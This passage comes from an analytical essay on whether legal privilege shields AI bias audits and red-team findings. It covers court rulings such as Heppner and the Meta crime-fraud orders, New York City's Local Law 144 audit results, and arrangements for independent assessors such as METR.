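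Her lawyer can also question the head of recruitment under oath. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court said that privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. The recruiter can refuse to repeat what the lawyers advised, but has to answer if asked whether the tool selects women less often than men, even if he or she learned this only from the lawyers' report, as Eichen and colleagues acknowledge. Clark Hill had tried to avoid such questions by saying that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. Boasberg rejected its privilege claims and ordered it to answer.

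She can therefore obtain the ratio, and she does not have to prove that the employer knew about it, because a disparate-impact claim requires no proof of intent. The memo would help her more if she alleged intentional discrimination or negligence, where the employer's knowledge matters.

The better version of the tool is harder for her to find because it does not appear in the ordinary hiring records. An equally effective alternative could win her the case, but her lawyer would have to ask the right employee about alternatives, or an expert would have to test the tool again. Privilege shields more in the red teaming of a chatbot, where the testers' prompts and the chatbot's answers may exist only in the lawyers' files.

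### Automated privilege

LuminosAI, the law firm's software spin-off, sells an automated version of this procedure. Luminos advertises that customers of its Legal Privilege Manager can "assert legal privilege over all AI risk assessments and documentation". Employees, vendors and red teams record risks in the software instead of in email or Slack. They first agree to a confidentiality statement, and the company keeps a record of each agreement.

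The software should help with restricted circulation, which is tedious to manage by hand. "Assert" is also accurate, since any company can assert privilege and a judge then decides whether it applies. But "all" is hard to reconcile with the 2024 article, in which the firm's own lawyers advised clients to keep legal testing apart from ordinary testing. If a company labels every assessment as privileged, it has no obvious separate track for ordinary business testing, and a judge may conclude, as in Capital One's case, that it would have done most of the work anyway.

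The ZwillGen Law Library raises a further difficulty. ZwillGen (2025) promised customers "automated and privileged assessments", including bias tests. In the same announcement, Burt explained that companies lack the time and money for a tailored legal review of each AI system. That is a good reason to automate, but an opponent could quote it to argue that no lawyer considered the particular system. ZwillGen would presumably answer that its lawyers' advice is built into the library and remains privileged whatever platform delivers it.

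When Eichen and colleagues wrote in 2024, no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, decided a related question in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his defense, and later shared them with his lawyers. The judge gave three reasons why they were not privileged:

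- Claude is not a lawyer, so the chats were not between a client and his lawyer.
- They were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties.
- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, and his lawyers had not told him to use it.

Heppner did not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. They also did not count as work product, because he had prepared them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

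Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a professional acting as their agent, citing *Kovel*. This is the most useful sentence in the opinion for LuminosAI, whose software is meant to put legal departments in charge. But the remark is hedged and concerns facts not before him, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists AI use at a lawyer's direction among the questions he left open, and contrasts his ruling with a Michigan federal court's ruling on a self-represented litigant who used ChatGPT. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and compare Heppner to a defendant who uses an AI translator, much as Friendly compared Kovel to an interpreter.

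Confidentiality is the easiest of Rakoff's objections for a business product to meet. BCLP's *Protecting Privilege and Confidentiality When Using AI Tools* (2026) suggests that Heppner might have won if his lawyers had directed the research, or if his provider had been bound by contract to keep his data confidential. Three lawyers at Milbank are more cautious in Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026). They argue that Rakoff's other objections apply equally when non-lawyers use a business-grade tool. They think a privilege claim is plausible only if lawyers control how the company deploys the tool and receive summaries so that they can follow up, and they call even these boundaries "untested".

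According to Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*, a lawyer's direction must also be "genuine, documented, and meaningful", and the lawyer must direct every step. A confidentiality statement that employees click through before recording a risk documents the direction, but it can't show that a lawyer actually directed the work.

Privilege therefore depends largely on how a company uses the software. If an employer's lawyer orders a bias test to decide whether the hiring tool is lawful, reads the 0.70 result and advises the employer what to do, automating the arithmetic should make little difference to the claim of privilege. If the recruiting department runs the same test before every update, and the lawyer only approved the template a year earlier, the employer will struggle to show that it was asking for legal advice.

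## What privileged audits keep from the public

When privilege works as intended, the people an AI system affects never see what the company's lawyers found. Critics object to this secrecy on several grounds, many of which apply to any audit a company keeps private, with or without lawyers. None of the critics discussed here was writing about Luminos.Law.

### Lawyers and public watchdogs

The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the duties of lawyers and auditors in *U.S. v. Arthur Young & Co* (1984). The Internal Revenue Service was investigating the oil company Amerada Hess over questionable payments and demanded files from its independent auditor, Arthur Young, including the accountants' analysis of taxes the company might still owe. An appeals court had protected that analysis by analogy with lawyers' work product, but the Supreme Court refused to. It reasoned that a lawyer is a confidential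 adviser who presents the client's case in the best light, while an accountant who certifies a public company's accounts has a "public watchdog" function and owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors.

New York City's law on hiring software defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", a phrase quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). A privileged audit is not an audit in that sense, because the lawyers and any data scientist who works for them serve the client. It is more like a private review of a company's books before the outside accountants arrive. Such a review can be useful, but an employer that advertises an "audit" of its hiring tool invites applicants to assume the audit was independent.

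Arthur Young's side also argued, much as Luminos.Law does, that companies would tell their auditors less if the government could read the files. The Court answered that an auditor who cannot get the facts must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and that responsible managers would not risk that. But this answer depends on securities law, which requires public companies to have their accounts audited, whereas a company with no duty to test its chatbot can avoid that risk by not testing it.

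### People who never learn of the harm

If the employer with the ratio of 0.70 reads its lawyers' memo and fixes its hiring tool, later applicants benefit. But nobody will tell the women in the first group that the tool would have selected 15 more of them at the men's rate.

A woman who sues can still obtain the hiring records and the recruiter's testimony when an audit is privileged, but that helps only if she already suspects the tool. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that job applicants often don't know that AI tools screen them, according to a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog. Their problem starts long before anyone claims privilege, and a notice that software will score their applications would probably help them more than access to a legal memo.

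Defenders of privilege can better reply that if the employer would not have tested the tool without privilege, the first group of women is no worse off for the secrecy, and later applicants are better off. That argument depends on whether the employer would have tested anyway.

### Publishing only the good results

A company does not need privilege to publicize a favorable finding and keep the rest to itself. In January 2021 HireVue announced that an audit by ORCAA had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the report, objected in *Fast Company* that the audit had covered a narrow use of the software and did not support such a broad claim. HireVue also restricted how people who downloaded the report could share it.

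Privilege can even discourage companies from boasting, because boasting risks waiving it. But a recent ruling suggests that general reassurances are fairly safe. The District of Columbia is suing Meta under its consumer protection law, and obtained messages in which Meta's researchers described advice from the company's lawyers. The District argued that Meta had waived privilege over its lawyers' advice about research when its president of global affairs denied, in a 2021 interview, that the company commissions research and then hides it. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected this argument in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* in October 2025, because the interview had disclosed no legal advice and the District did not allege that Meta was seeking an advantage in litigation.

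An employer that says "we take bias seriously and test for it" is probably on the safe side of that line, but one that publishes the ratio for women from its lawyers' audit while withholding the ratio for Black applicants has crossed it.

Even without partial disclosure, an employer can have its lawyers test the tool in private, fix what they find, and then commission a public audit that it expects to pass. Applicants benefit if the repair is real, but not if the employer has merely learned which data make the tool look best. New York requires employers to disclose when they leave historical data out of an audit, which makes this kind of data selection easier to detect.

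### Lessons that do not spread

Other companies cannot learn from a fault they never hear about. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) argues more generally that unpublished audit reports hold back public knowledge of auditing standards.

People at the firm shifted their position on disclosure. In 2020 the founders urged companies to report AI incidents publicly where feasible, and in 2021 Hall favored making audits compulsory. Three years later, Eichen and colleagues advised that the "safest course of action" was to disclose nothing from red teaming to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and high-level.

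A client who followed the 2024 article's advice on keeping privilege would have little to contribute to the public record that the founders wanted. Burt and Hall's broad definition of an incident covers most of what a successful red team produces, although one could distinguish an incident in use from a fault that testers find. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the founders were recommending a practice for the whole field, while the 2024 article was advising an individual client.

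Law firms can pass on some lessons without naming clients, as DLA Piper and ZwillGen have done in their papers on red teaming. Such papers cover testing methods, but a hospital can't learn from them whether the chatbot it is about to buy has already failed someone else's test.

### How privilege can change the testing

The best evidence that privilege affects the quality of the work comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, published in 2023, relied on interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about what happens after a data breach. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) gives the number of interviews as 69. The interviewees described lawyers who, to keep an investigation confidential,

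- told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defenses;
- restricted direct contact between the investigators and the client;
- insisted on investigators who did not know the client's networks;
- kept the conclusions from most of the client's own staff;
- refused to give insurers, regulators or police anything in writing.

Law firms were also increasingly telling investigators not to write a final report. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm's blog that advised clients to "consider having no [investigative] reports prepared". Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices substantially impair companies' ability to learn from a breach and fix its causes. Insurers also find it harder to tell which security measures are effective.

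Interviews like those in the study can establish that a practice exists and explain why lawyers adopt it, but they cannot measure how often it happens or how many later breaches it causes. The researchers did more to check their findings in a related paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which combined 69 expert interviews with data on commercial relationships and a workshop to validate the results.

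Some of this applies directly to AI. Eichen and colleagues recommend a separate vendor and restricted circulation, which are milder versions of two practices on the list and have similar drawbacks. A tester who has never seen the hiring tool may take longer to discover that it penalizes gaps in employment, and an engineer who never reads the finding cannot fix the fault.

Other parts apply less well to AI audits. Breach lawyers arrive after the damage, when a lawsuit is likely and the evidence may be disappearing. An AI audit usually happens earlier, and somebody else can repeat the test if the company keeps the old version of the model. Luminos.Law's lawyers and data scientists also worked in the same firm, so the lawyers had less reason to keep the testers from dealing directly with the client. Burt also advised documenting everything, the opposite of asking for no report.

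The incentive is the same, though, because advice about repairs weakens a claim of privilege in either field. It is unknown whether lawyers who audit AI keep such advice out of their reports. Researchers could find out by interviewing AI testers, as this study interviewed breach investigators.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the materials of a breach investigation whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in exchange requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Under a similar rule for the hiring tool, the employer might be able to keep its engineers' candid emails confidential but have to publish the selection rates. The rule would also remove the main reason for running the tests through a law firm.

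### Would companies test without privilege?

The main reply to all these objections is that secret tests are better than none. That reply works only if fear of lawsuits would otherwise stop companies from testing and privilege removes enough of that fear.

The Meta case offers some evidence for the first part. The disputed documents were four sets of messages among Meta's researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when the company already faced litigation over teenagers' mental health. According to the D.C. Superior Court, one described Meta's lawyers trying to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers because of the litigation risk. Two others passed on advice to remove passages about teenagers' developmental vulnerability that government investigators might use. If the court read the messages correctly, fear of litigation did discourage research at Meta.

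But lawyers were already involved there, and they still advised putting less of the research on the record, even though privilege might have applied. That advice is more consistent with the breach study than with Luminos.Law's argument.

Williams ordered Meta to hand over the messages under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications in which a client gets a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. D.C. courts extend the exception to other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to "obfuscate its potential liability", but said she was not deciding whether it had. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

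Two California courts looked at the same four documents in 2026 and disagreed with her. The federal court refused to apply the exception because earlier versions of the research still existed, and it ordered Meta to produce those versions instead (Berman, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, 2026). A state court in Los Angeles went further, holding that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research and on "whether research findings should be made public", as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation (quoted in U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, 2026).

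The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, argued that Williams's reasoning could expose any advice on reducing legal risk, and that the uncertainty would deter companies from seeking advice. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn her orders because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the Chamber's summary (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal is not an endorsement. The federal court in California has kept to its view. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang rejected another attempt by state attorneys general to obtain Meta's messages with its lawyers, but ordered the company to produce more versions of a slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

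For an AI audit, these rulings differ little in practice. Under all of them, a lawyer should be safe telling an employer what a ratio of 0.70 means for its chances in court, but is in danger if the advice is to have data scientists erase the 0.70 from their files during a lawsuit. The exception can help preserve existing evidence, but it does not make a company create any, and on the Los Angeles court's reasoning a lawyer may privately advise the employer never to calculate the ratio.

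### New York City's publication rule

A legislature can also require companies to run the test and publish the results. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. The audit covers race and gender, and the law sets no passing score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and researchers then checked their findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

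The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

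The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios (about 2%) were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, yet audit workers interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas, though the researchers could not establish why.

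They suggest that lawyers may be advising clients not to publish. A violation costs $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year by their calculation, while a discrimination case can cost much more. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, because the auditors reported only that clients withheld audits, not what lawyers had advised.

Enforcement has been weak as well. The city's consumer agency relied on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one, according to the company blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

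Law firms have responded by offering more privileged work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside counsel conduct "a privileged review of current bias audits", to find and fix gaps before they lead to penalties. An employer might then have a short public audit and a franker private critique of it. The critique could well improve the next public audit, but applicants would see only the audits.

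Local Law 144 therefore reflects poorly on compulsory publication, but many of its problems come from its design. A law that specified which tools it covered, collected the audits in one public register and gave the regulator power to investigate would be a fairer test. Employers withheld some of the audits even though they were supposed to be public, which counts against the idea that privilege is what keeps AI audits secret.

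### Assessors who can publish

The largest AI developers have begun to admit outsiders on different terms. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

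METR's first results show the value of this arrangement and its limits. In November METR publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much the company's AI research had sped up. A law firm would have needed its client's consent to publish such a criticism. But Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

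Readers of METR's redacted assessment know that something is missing, whereas applicants to a company with a privileged audit may not know that anyone tested the tool. The assessors' freedom to publish is also hard to reconcile with privilege.

Governments are starting to require outside audits too. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

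Neither measure applies to ordinary employers that use hiring tools, the kind of company for which Luminos.Law's bias tests were useful. A law can also require an audit without requiring the company to publish it, and the KBR case showed that privilege can cover even an investigation that regulations require. A legislature that wants the public to see the results has to specify which ones companies must publish.
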